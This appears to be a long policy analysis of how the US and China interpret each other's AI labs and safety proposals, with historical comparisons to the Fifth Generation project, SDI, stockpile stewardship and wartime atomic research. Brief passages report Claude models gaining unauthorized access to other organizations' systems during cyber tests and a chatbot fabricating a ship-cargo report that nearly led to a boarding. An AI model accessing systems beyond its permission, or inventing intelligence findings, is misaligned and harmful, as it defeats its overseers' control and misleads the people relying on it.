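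One study found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one military contract and examined the 338 that had won two or more. Nearly three quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, but most of the top winners were state-owned defense companies and research institutions with long military ties. The Institute of Automation, which helped develop Wuhan's main AI model, won five contracts, including one for algorithms that pick out magnetic signals, probably for advanced sensors. It also holds patents on drone swarms and air combat, so an American suspicion that it does military work would be correct.

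Some American officials go further. William LaPlante, a former head of acquisition at the Pentagon, said that for the Chinese "it's all integrated: academic, commercial, military", according to the research firm Kharon. The law partly supports this view, because a firm that does business in the United States can count as a "Chinese military company" just for contributing to military-civil fusion, as USC's *DoD 1260 List* explains. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD to its list of such companies. Alibaba replied that it was not part of any fusion strategy, and the Chinese embassy accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese military*.

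American and Chinese labs also differ in what they can refuse their governments. Anthropic publicly turned down the Pentagon, which a state-backed Chinese lab could hardly do, even if its researchers were sincere.

The contract data do not show that all Chinese AI organizations are integrated with the military. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, a small fraction of Chinese military spending, and averaged about $256,000 each. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts, so the real total must be higher. But a Wuhan trade association counted 995 AI companies in that city alone in 2023, so most Chinese AI organizations have probably never won a published military contract. McFaul and colleagues are unsure whether the fusion policy caused the pattern they found, and note that Beijing now uses the term less often in public.

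They recommend restrictions based on evidence, so that harmless cooperation can continue. Bresnick doubts this will happen and sees momentum toward a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy", as CSET reported. A Chinese safety lab could therefore be judged more by its sponsor's reputation than by its own conduct.

### American estimates of Chinese progress

A government that suspects a foreign lab also has to judge how capable the lab is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. Before this, Americans had mostly underestimated China, whereas the Allies had overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb. Hannas and colleagues concluded that the gap between American and Chinese AI was narrower than people had thought and that the United States had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's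 AI Policy at the Crossroads*, think China's own leaders were surprised too. If so, even a spy in a Chinese ministry might not have given Washington much warning.

The mood then changed quickly. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted an American AI executive who said that claims of an 18-month lead obscured the truth and that the lead was "closer to three months". Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the same committee, cited a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023. The gap may have been smaller than average just after R1, so the executive could have been nearly right at the time.

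GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, caused similar alarm in 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that it matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long tasks. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought China might have much better private models and called it arrogant to assume otherwise. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Others doubted that China had the chips and data to compete at the frontier.

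At the time, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so comparing GLM-5.2 with a model already on the market made the gap look smaller than it was. Stamos's point suggests the gap could be narrower, since Chinese companies could also be holding models back. But a company short of chips has less to hold back, and releasing a model soon after training it helps attract users.

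Some Americans also argue that Chinese progress is partly borrowed. After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, American officials accused the company of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's government rejected the charge and argued that companies in both countries commonly use the technique, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of what China could build alone, and Americans who treat every strong Chinese model as a sign of independent strength overestimate China.

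### Whether American policy speeded up

DeepSeek's R1 did not prompt the main American plans for an AI race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI program two months before R1 appeared, and Trump announced Stargate the day after the release, too soon to be a response. But alarm over R1 probably made such plans easier to defend. By March 2026, the Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) was describing a contest over AI that would shape the global balance of power for decades.

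The United States responded to DeepSeek most clearly by trying to slow China down. The House committee wanted the government to "double down" on export controls and also prepare for their failure, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities around Chinese AI tool*. In March 2025 the government added 80 organizations, most of them Chinese and including the Beijing Academy, to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). But it had restricted chip sales since October 2022 and had listed Zhipu days before R1 came out, so DeepSeek may have increased its use of these tools but did not start it. After Kimi K3, Washington threatened sanctions. In September 2026 it made further accusations of distillation, which Beijing called groundless,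 according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Chinese progress also gave Americans an argument against caution. One security researcher told Axios that restricting access to the best American models could leave defenders unable to anticipate what Chinese models would soon do. Officials who accepted that argument might release models sooner and with fewer checks. They did not simply do this in 2026, since Trump also created the secret process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

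### How much the safety work counted

These labs are imperfect evidence of how the United States would treat a lab that describes its work as safety research, because all of them also build models for general use and some openly seek AGI. No Chinese lab has told Washington that it trains models only to study their dangers. Still, years of safety meetings and open publication did not keep the Beijing Academy off the Entity List. If the military charge is true, the listing shows only that safety work does not excuse military work. If it is false, the academy's openness did not correct a mistake, which would be much worse news for a sincere safety lab.

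Shanghai AI Laboratory was not among the twelve organizations in the rule that listed the academy, but there is too little evidence to credit its safety research. Officials may have had no evidence of military work, or may not have looked for any. The safety research seems to have made American specialists who wanted someone to talk to more willing to hear from the lab, but there is no sign that it affected decisions about chips.

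A Chinese lab that wanted the United States to trust it more would have to show whom it worked for. It could publish its customers, contracts and funding sources, which foreigners could compare with the Chinese military's own notices. It would still have trouble proving that it had no secret customers.

An American lab would face the same problem if China applied the American standard, which allows a lab to be listed for a significant risk of future involvement. If the lab belonged to the Energy Department, Beijing could cite the department's weapons work and list the lab as soon as it opened.

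## How proposals made in the name of AI safety have been read

Neither the American programs nor the Chinese labs tested whether a rival would believe a government that said it was acting for safety. The closest available test came in September 2026, when the head of an American AI company argued that AI had become dangerous enough to justify slowing it down, and Chinese officials and newspapers replied. Less than two weeks later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks.

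### A slowdown that would keep the American lead

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports his prediction that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also thought a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

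The same essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Amodei asked Washington to keep refusing to sell China the best chips and the machines that make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could while preserving American companies' lead over China, according to a Reuters report that Chen Qingrui (2026) cites in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

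Epoch AI calculated that the American lead averaged seven months. If the lead is that long, American companies could pause for at most seven months before Chinese companies caught up, unless the Chinese companies paused too. If export controls delayed China by another month, the pause could last a month longer. Someone who sincerely feared AI and doubted that Beijing would slow down would therefore ask for chip controls, but so would someone who only wanted the United States to win.

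The Global Times dismissed the essay in an editorial the next day, treating the call for a slowdown as cover for other aims. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest.

President Trump had rejected the proposal even faster. Asked on Sunday whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. He likened AI's critics to "very negative forces", though he also said he would put guardrails in place. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and warned against losing the American edge over China.

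In the remarks quoted by the press, Guo objected to what Amodei had said about China but did not deny that AI is dangerous. Chen Qingrui's article even lists recent evidence of the danger, all from American companies. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. Chen repeats these findings without suggesting that anyone invented them, and argues that the winner of a race could not escape the risks either.

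A writer at a Chinese state newspaper accepted the American evidence of danger but rejected an American plan for dealing with it. Beijing might treat a government safety lab the same way, believing its reports of failure but distrusting any policy that Washington based on them. However, Chinese state media lose nothing by repeating news of American failures. An American finding that Chinese models were dangerous would probably meet more resistance.

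The essay's contents are enough to explain the Chinese reply without appealing to reactive devaluation, the habit of discounting whatever an opponent proposes. The essay proposed that China go without chips so that its rivals could slow down and still be ahead. Even a Chinese official who was certain of Amodei's sincerity would have had good reason to refuse.

Chinese commentators also distinguished among the Americans, whereas Li and Yang had lumped them together over Stargate. Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University, told the Global Times that officials in Washington feared a slowdown would let China catch up faster, and that this fear was pushing safety aside. That is close to what Trump and Johnson had just said. Xin objected that safety rules might "lock in existing technological advantages", which fairly describes a slowdown designed to preserve a lead.

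The episode is mixed evidence of how China would read a state safety lab. Amodei spoke for a company and was proposing that it build less. A state lab would build more, and its government would also command an army, so the lab could easily look worse. But a lab could be founded without asking anything of China or mentioning an American lead. The ministry was also answering a reporter's question ten days before a summit, when it had strong reason to denounce chip controls. Its reply is therefore better evidence of China's bargaining position than of what Chinese officials privately thought about Amodei's motives.

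### The summit and the incident channel

In Beijing in May, before the essay appeared, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold official talks on AI risk (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The former American officials in Chow's article favored the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable argument for persuading skeptical Americans, but it would also give Chinese officials who read it grounds to suspect that an American who wanted to discuss safety or visit a Chinese lab had come to collect intelligence.

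China and the United States held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator writing on Huxiu, places the September session at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters on September 20. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer for eight hours. China attended even though American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation twelve days earlier.

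Wang thinks a near miss at sea led to the agreement. CNN reported on September 18 that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the spring, during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

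Wang's evidence for the link is that the negotiators met two days after the story came out, but the two governments had agreed on talks four months earlier, and neither has connected the two events. The story matters to a safety lab because analysts judging a foreign lab might well use similar tools, and an invented claim about the lab's purpose would take far longer to disprove than one about a ship's cargo.

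Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, but that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published short statements saying they had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither promised to slow down, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

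The U.S. and Chinese governments were trying to prevent misunderstandings, but they issued different accounts of what they had agreed to call the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the new body the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese official statements have continued to use "artificial intelligence".

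Beijing's tone had changed completely since its reply to Amodei, though the proposals themselves were very different. By September 28 it was describing dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

| Proposal | What China would do | What the United States would do | Chinese response in public |
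|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's slowdown | Go without the best chips and help to slow development worldwide | Slow down, but only while keeping its lead | A warning against fearmongering |
| Dialogue and incident channel | Exchange views and report serious incidents | The same | An "important pathway" |
| Human control of major military decisions | Keep people involved | The same | Xi also called for AI to remain under human control |

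China welcomed the proposals that bound both countries equally, but agreeing to them required little sacrifice. By Kydd's reasoning, a step that even a hostile state would willingly take reveals little about its intentions. The dialogue is therefore weak evidence that either side trusts the other's motives, though it lets them ask each other questions. A safety lab that offered China the same access it requested in return would at least avoid the feature of Amodei's plan that Chinese commentators attacked most.

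### What has happened since

The Chinese negotiators had been short of time in September and planned to take up specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian). The post set out three topics. The two countries would agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behavior count as a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and with what information, as well as the consequences of failing to report. They would also open discussions of AI to more countries.

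On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", let the two countries share good practice in testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention penalties for failing to report.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On the same trip, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China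 Safety Coordination* (2026).

Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. On November 24 the Chinese business outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article proposing that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in major military operations and that AI should not conduct them autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but doesn't mention military operations. If the American version is right, the leaders promised to limit how their states will use powerful AI, which is the kind of promise that the war game facilitators' observations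 seemed to favor. But neither country has described a way to check it, and it may depend heavily on the people who made it. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

One difficulty with the plan to exchange testing methods is that the White House has not published its framework for testing frontier models. American negotiators can show their Chinese counterparts selected parts of it, but the Chinese would have no public text to compare them with. China has not complained about this in its statements on the dialogue. Beijing has secrets of its own to protect and may prefer not to raise the subject, so its silence does not show trust. If Washington founded a safety lab under the same rules, a Chinese engineer would know that the lab tested its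 models but not what counted as passing.

Meanwhile, the United States was following the part of Amodei's advice that hurt China. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department did almost exactly what he had asked and further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese organizations rent computing power. Bessent said afterward that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

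Washington had rejected the slowdown and tightened export controls. The United States had been tightening them since 2022, and the latest round had other causes, including a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive that had put chip exports in the news. But a Chinese analyst who had suspected in September that talk of AI safety would end in new restrictions on China could now point to the new controls. An American government that opened a safety lab in the same month as it introduced export controls would encourage people to connect the two.

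Nothing in this record suggests that Amodei's essay made China speed up. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the Global Times that the United States would not be able to hold back Chinese progress, which is a boast rather than a plan. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best China could buy under license, because they were trying to build their own. He had an interest in making the controls look successful, but if he was right, China was not using every advanced chip it could get. It had some room to accelerate and chose to build its own supply instead.

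### What "safety" means in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field usually use "safety" for accidents and models that escape control, and "security" for threats from enemies such as spies, hackers and hostile states. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean either or both, so the translator has to choose. Xinhua's English report has Xi warning of AI's "security risks", while EconoTimes put "safety coordination" in its headline about the same remarks.

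The word also belongs to a political doctrine. In 2014 Xi set out a broad idea of national security that covers the economy, culture, technology and much else. Its foundation is political security, which means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, began a September 2026 essay on AI with political security. He also called for China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

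Chinese institutions mean different things by AI safety. An American could easily conclude from Chen's essay that Chinese officials mean censorship, and for his ministry that is partly true, since its job is to protect the Party. But the essay's order of topics also follows the doctrine expected of a security minister. Yuyuan Tantian's post is mostly about models that escape or go out of control, which an American safety researcher would recognize as a safety concern. It also fits Xiao Qian's account of the worries that experts in both countries share. A Chinese government lab for AI *anquan* might work on deceptive models, censorship or both, and Americans could not tell which from its name.

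English names can also become ambiguous in Chinese. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and English-speaking readers took the change as a move toward national security. Both names have the same natural Chinese translation, and a translator who wants to distinguish them has to use a less common word for "security", such as *anbao*. If Washington founded a "Super Intelligence Safety Laboratory", a literal Chinese translation of the name could equally mean a laboratory for the security of superintelligence.

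A Chinese official might therefore believe the lab's stated purpose and still find the lab threatening. Someone trained in Xi's doctrine would expect a state body for *anquan* to protect the state that runs it from foreign rivals as well as faulty machines. To avoid this reading, the lab's founders would have to describe its work in narrower terms than "safety". They could say that it studies how AI models come to deceive their developers and how to prevent this, and that no military or intelligence agency may use its models.

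## Earlier state research programs that rivals read as threats

Governments have often had to decide what a rival's research program was for. In some older cases, historians can compare what foreign governments believed about a program with what its researchers were doing. Nobody can yet do this for Stargate or the Chinese labs. The four cases here are a civilian AI project, a weapons program that its government called defensive, an effort to keep old nuclear warheads safe, and the secret atomic research of the Second World War.

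### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The project's engineers wanted machines with many processors that would reason from stored knowledge and be easier to use in Japanese. As Garvey (2018) points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, they had no plans to make commercial products, let alone take over the world economy.

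Foreigners could see almost everything about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry consulted Western experts while planning it and announced it at an international conference in Tokyo in 1981. Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist whose work had partly inspired the project, praised it at the conference and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning of a Japanese threat. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan had to dominate the computer industry because it lacked natural resources. They warned that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

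The ministry's openness did not prevent alarm and probably added to it, because the published goals were so ambitious. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the foreign government delegations concluded from the Tokyo conference that Japan had a better way of organizing industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. A safety lab's published charter could cause the same alarm if it promised models far beyond anything companies had built.

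Britain responded with the Alvey program, a joint research effort by companies, universities and government. In April 1983 Lord Trefgarne, a government minister, told the House of Lords that individual companies could not be expected to answer the Japanese initiative alone, according to Hansard (1983), the record of British parliamentary debates. The research would cost £350 million over five years, and the government would pay about £200 million of it from money already allocated to three departments. When asked what Japan was now spending, Trefgarne said he had no reliable figures beyond those in an earlier report. The government had no plans to work with Japan, but he did not rule it out.

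The European Commission set up a similar program called ESPRIT. Treleaven's view that it was a response to the Tokyo conference fits the dates better than Garvey's view that the large American response to Japan inspired it. Trefgarne mentioned in April 1983 that British companies were already taking part in ESPRIT, eight months before Congress approved the American money. The American budget may still have affected ESPRIT's size.

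| Program | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation | ¥54 billion, or about $417 million | Parallel computers, free software and trained engineers, but many missed goals |
| American Strategic Computing | $1 billion over ten years | Faster parallel computers, speech recognition and planning software, but no machine that could reason like a person |
| Britain's Alvey | £350 million over five years, including industry's share | Closer links between companies and universities |
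| Europe's ESPRIT | $1.5 billion over five years | Researchers who worked together across borders |

The Japanese figures come from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), which puts the staff at only about 100 young engineers. Garvey gives Alvey's budget as $500 million, which brings the cost of the three responses to about $3 billion, seven times that of the project that prompted them, although industry paid part of the European totals.

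By 1992 the computer industry was moving in a different direction from the technology the Japanese engineers had chosen, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The report also mentions that Japan was starting another national computing program, Real World Computing. That program caused no comparable alarm abroad, probably because the Fifth Generation had disappointed and Japan's economy was in trouble.

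### Alarm and fundraising in Washington

The largest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) draws on interviews and internal documents to show how the initiative's founders used the Japanese threat.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted the program because he thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that years of tight budgets had left talented researchers at American universities short of money. In his first proposal, in 1982, he justified the level of spending by competition with Japan. A draft the following spring cited competition with the Soviet Union instead.

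Kahn and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had both visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and on the wrong path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument.

The alarm in Congress was genuine. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He urged DARPA to spend much more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. Battista was thinking of cars and microelectronics, where Japan had gained on American companies. He judged the project by what its sponsor had done elsewhere, as did the Chinese readers who saw Genesis as part of a wider American bid for supremacy.

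The people who had studied the Japanese project most closely were among the least worried by it, and they raised money from people who knew less. A rival's spending is therefore a poor guide to what its experts believe.

The American program was also more military than the project it answered. Cooper insisted on military uses that Congress could easily understand, such as a robot vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Some American computer scientists accused DARPA of building "killer robots". Others thought the program was a front for Reagan's missile shield, because Cooper had presented it to Congress three weeks after Reagan announced the shield and says he named both. Roland and Shiman found no evidence that it was a front, and Cooper distrusted the missile shield and moved as much of it as he could out of DARPA. If American experts could misread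 an American program because of its name and timing, foreign analysts could easily misread a safety lab the same way.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a plan to develop ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. He presented it as purely protective. Historians have written about it almost entirely from American sources, according to *The Strategic Offense Initiative* in Physics Today. Pavel Podvig's article *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* instead draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet Communist Party's leadership on the defense industry.

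Soviet leaders immediately objected that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would help an American first strike, as critics later said of George W. Bush's missile shield. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defenses. Soviet leaders also saw SDI, new American missiles in Europe and the modernization of American nuclear forces as one coordinated attempt to change the balance.

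For more than a year, Soviet leaders did little about the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) itself beyond protesting. The commission that oversaw Soviet weapons development planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found that none of them concerned the American plan. In July 1985, the arms industry persuaded the leadership to approve two large research packages on missile defense and space weapons, which looked on paper like a Soviet SDI.

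Most of the projects in these packages predated SDI. Skif, a satellite designed to carry a laser weapon, dated from 1976. One package included nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite then in development, even the Mir space station, probably because this gave the industry more reliable funding. A foreign analyst who added up the two packages would have greatly overestimated how much SDI had sped up Soviet programs. Podvig thinks the response put no measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy, contrary to the popular belief that SDI helped bankrupt the country.

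A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had already concluded that even prototypes of weapons based on lasers and similar technology were unlikely before about 2000. The industry kept making proposals, but in October 1986 the leadership also asked for ways to defeat an American missile shield. Engineers suggested shorter-burning missile engines, decoys, and missiles that spun so a laser could not keep heating one spot. One design put eight second stages on a single missile to give the defenders more targets. Most of the ideas used proven technology and were fairly cheap.

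Confidence in these countermeasures helped Soviet leaders drop their demand for limits on SDI in 1987 and go ahead with arms reductions. By then they had decided that their own space weapons were an obstacle to a deal. In February 1987 they removed the weapons experiments from a Skif test craft, which failed to reach orbit in May because of a software error.

The Soviet Union could wait because SDI was far from working and would be cheap to counter. A rival that feared an American AI lab would have less time if AI progress were fast, and it is unclear what cheap countermeasure it would have. Defensive software and a secure nuclear arsenal might work, but a government would have to be confident in them before it could relax. SDI also left a legacy in the gliding warhead that Soviet engineers developed to evade missile defenses. It flew in 1990 and again in 2004, when Russia presented it as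 part of its answer to a new American system.

Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet Union by offering to share American missile defense technology. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not sell him oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery. An American lab that offered China its safety methods while Washington refused to sell it advanced chips would invite the same reply. The lab could respond by handing over a method that already worked, whereas the system Reagan offered to share did not exist.

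In the 1980s the Pentagon wrongly claimed that Soviet lasers at Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan, could threaten satellites. According to Podvig, the main Soviet program to build lasers for missile defense had ended in 1978 because the lasers did not perform well enough. In 1989 the Soviet government let American scientists and members of Congress visit the site, where they found lasers far too weak to threaten satellites. Visitors could judge a laser by its power, but a visit to an AI lab would reveal much less about what its models could do.

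### Stockpile stewardship

The program most like a safety lab is probably the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which the United States set up after it ended nuclear test explosions in 1992. The government wanted to know whether its aging warheads were still safe and would still work. Scientists in the program use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without setting off a nuclear explosion, take X-rays of imploding mock weapons, and fire giant lasers at capsules of fusion fuel. They use the results to check computer simulations of warheads. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes these tools, all of which could also help people design new weapons.

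Rivals could read about the program's second purpose in public documents. In the law that established the program, found in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021), Congress listed preserving American skill in nuclear weapons, including their design, before the safety of the stockpile. The U.S. Department of Energy's web page *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* refers to "designing, manufacturing, and sustaining weapons without nuclear explosive testing".

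India complained the loudest, through its ambassador Arundhati Ghose, that the nuclear powers could go on improving their arsenals in laboratories under the test ban treaty being negotiated in 1996. India refused to sign the treaty and tested its own weapons two years later, though its rivalries with Pakistan and China were more important reasons than the laboratory research.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on September 24, 1996, the second country to do so. Its disarmament ambassador, Sha Zukang, regretted that the treaty did not commit nuclear powers not to use the weapons first, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* reports that China also feared abuse of on-site inspections and wanted every country able to test a nuclear weapon to join before the treaty took effect. None of these objections was about American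 laboratories. China may have preferred not to criticize methods it intended to use itself.

American defenders of stewardship argue that it did not lead to better weapons. NIPP complains that the end of testing froze the performance of American warheads, while China kept testing until 1996 and greatly improved its own. According to *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), a paper from CGSR, a research center at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, the United States reshaped its weapons complex after the Cold War to maintain existing warheads and did not equip it to produce new kinds at scale. NIPP and Livermore both want a stronger arsenal, so they have reason to stress American weakness. But if they are right, rivals who suspected the program of producing new weapons were largely wrong for about thirty years.

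Rivals who read stockpile stewardship as a threat may soon be right. CGSR says that the weapons complex has begun to change its culture in response to calls for more urgency. Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* reports that researchers in the stewardship program now do experiments that contribute to new warheads for land-based missiles. This gives rivals a precedent for worrying that a later government could put a safety lab's models to other uses.

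China responded to American stockpile stewardship largely by building similar facilities, and Americans read these the way Indians had read the American ones. Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler argue that China is building fusion facilities to improve its weapons simulations and future designs. They say American fusion machines help maintain confidence in the stockpile, but also say the machines matter for adapting the American arsenal quickly.

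Each side also suspects the other of breaking the ban on explosive tests. President Trump has said that Russia and China test in secret, and NIPP accuses China of low-yield tests since 1996. The treaty's on-site inspections could help settle such claims, but CAPSS notes that they cannot take place until the treaty is in force. The US Energy Department had scheduled an underground experiment for April 2025, but its nuclear weapons agency would not tell the Exchange Monitor, a trade newsletter, whether it had taken place. Such an experiment would be legal under the treaty, and the silence may have been routine, but a suspicious analyst in Beijing could take it as a sign of concealment.

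### Atomic research in the Second World War

Wartime governments did not announce the purpose of their atomic research, so rivals had to infer it from fragments of evidence. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. Flyorov concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

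Flyorov was right to suspect an American bomb program, but the missing papers were weaker evidence than they looked. American physicists had begun holding back papers in 1940 on their own initiative, mainly to keep results from Germany. At the time, their government was spending very little on the subject. The journals Flyorov read in Voronezh would probably have looked much the same if Roosevelt had decided against a bomb, so by the reasoning of the earlier calculation, the gap should have raised his suspicion only slightly. A safety lab that withheld dangerous findings would leave the same kind of gap in the published research.

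Flyorov's letter probably mattered less than the work of Soviet spies, who had been passing on British findings since the autumn of 1941. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. But the country was fighting for survival, and it did not put enormous resources into a bomb until after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. A rival that sees a serious threat may still respond slowly because it lacks the means, as China might if it is short of chips.

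The Allies made the opposite mistake about Germany and overestimated its progress toward a bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled, and it was getting heavy water, which some reactors use, from a plant in occupied Norway. This was consistent with a bomb program, and many Manhattan Project scientists feared they were behind. But by the summer of 1942, German officials had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. Germany kept the research small, spent roughly a thousandth of what the Americans did, and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

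The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1942, since overlooking a real bomb program would have been catastrophic. But it led them to sabotage a program that was far from producing a bomb. Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the heavy water plant in Norway in 1943, American bombers attacked it later that year, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water, killing Norwegian civilians.

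In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found German papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. It employed more than 100,000 people by then, and the United States was still at war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of the year, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Similarly, a rival that had already accelerated its own program because it feared a safety lab might not slow down even if it later saw proof that the lab was harmless.

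### Comparing the cases

| Program | Declared purpose | What rivals could see | What they concluded | What they did | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fifth Generation** | Better computers for Japanese society | Nearly everything, including the plans | Japan might take over the computer industry | Started larger programs of their own, one of them military | No |
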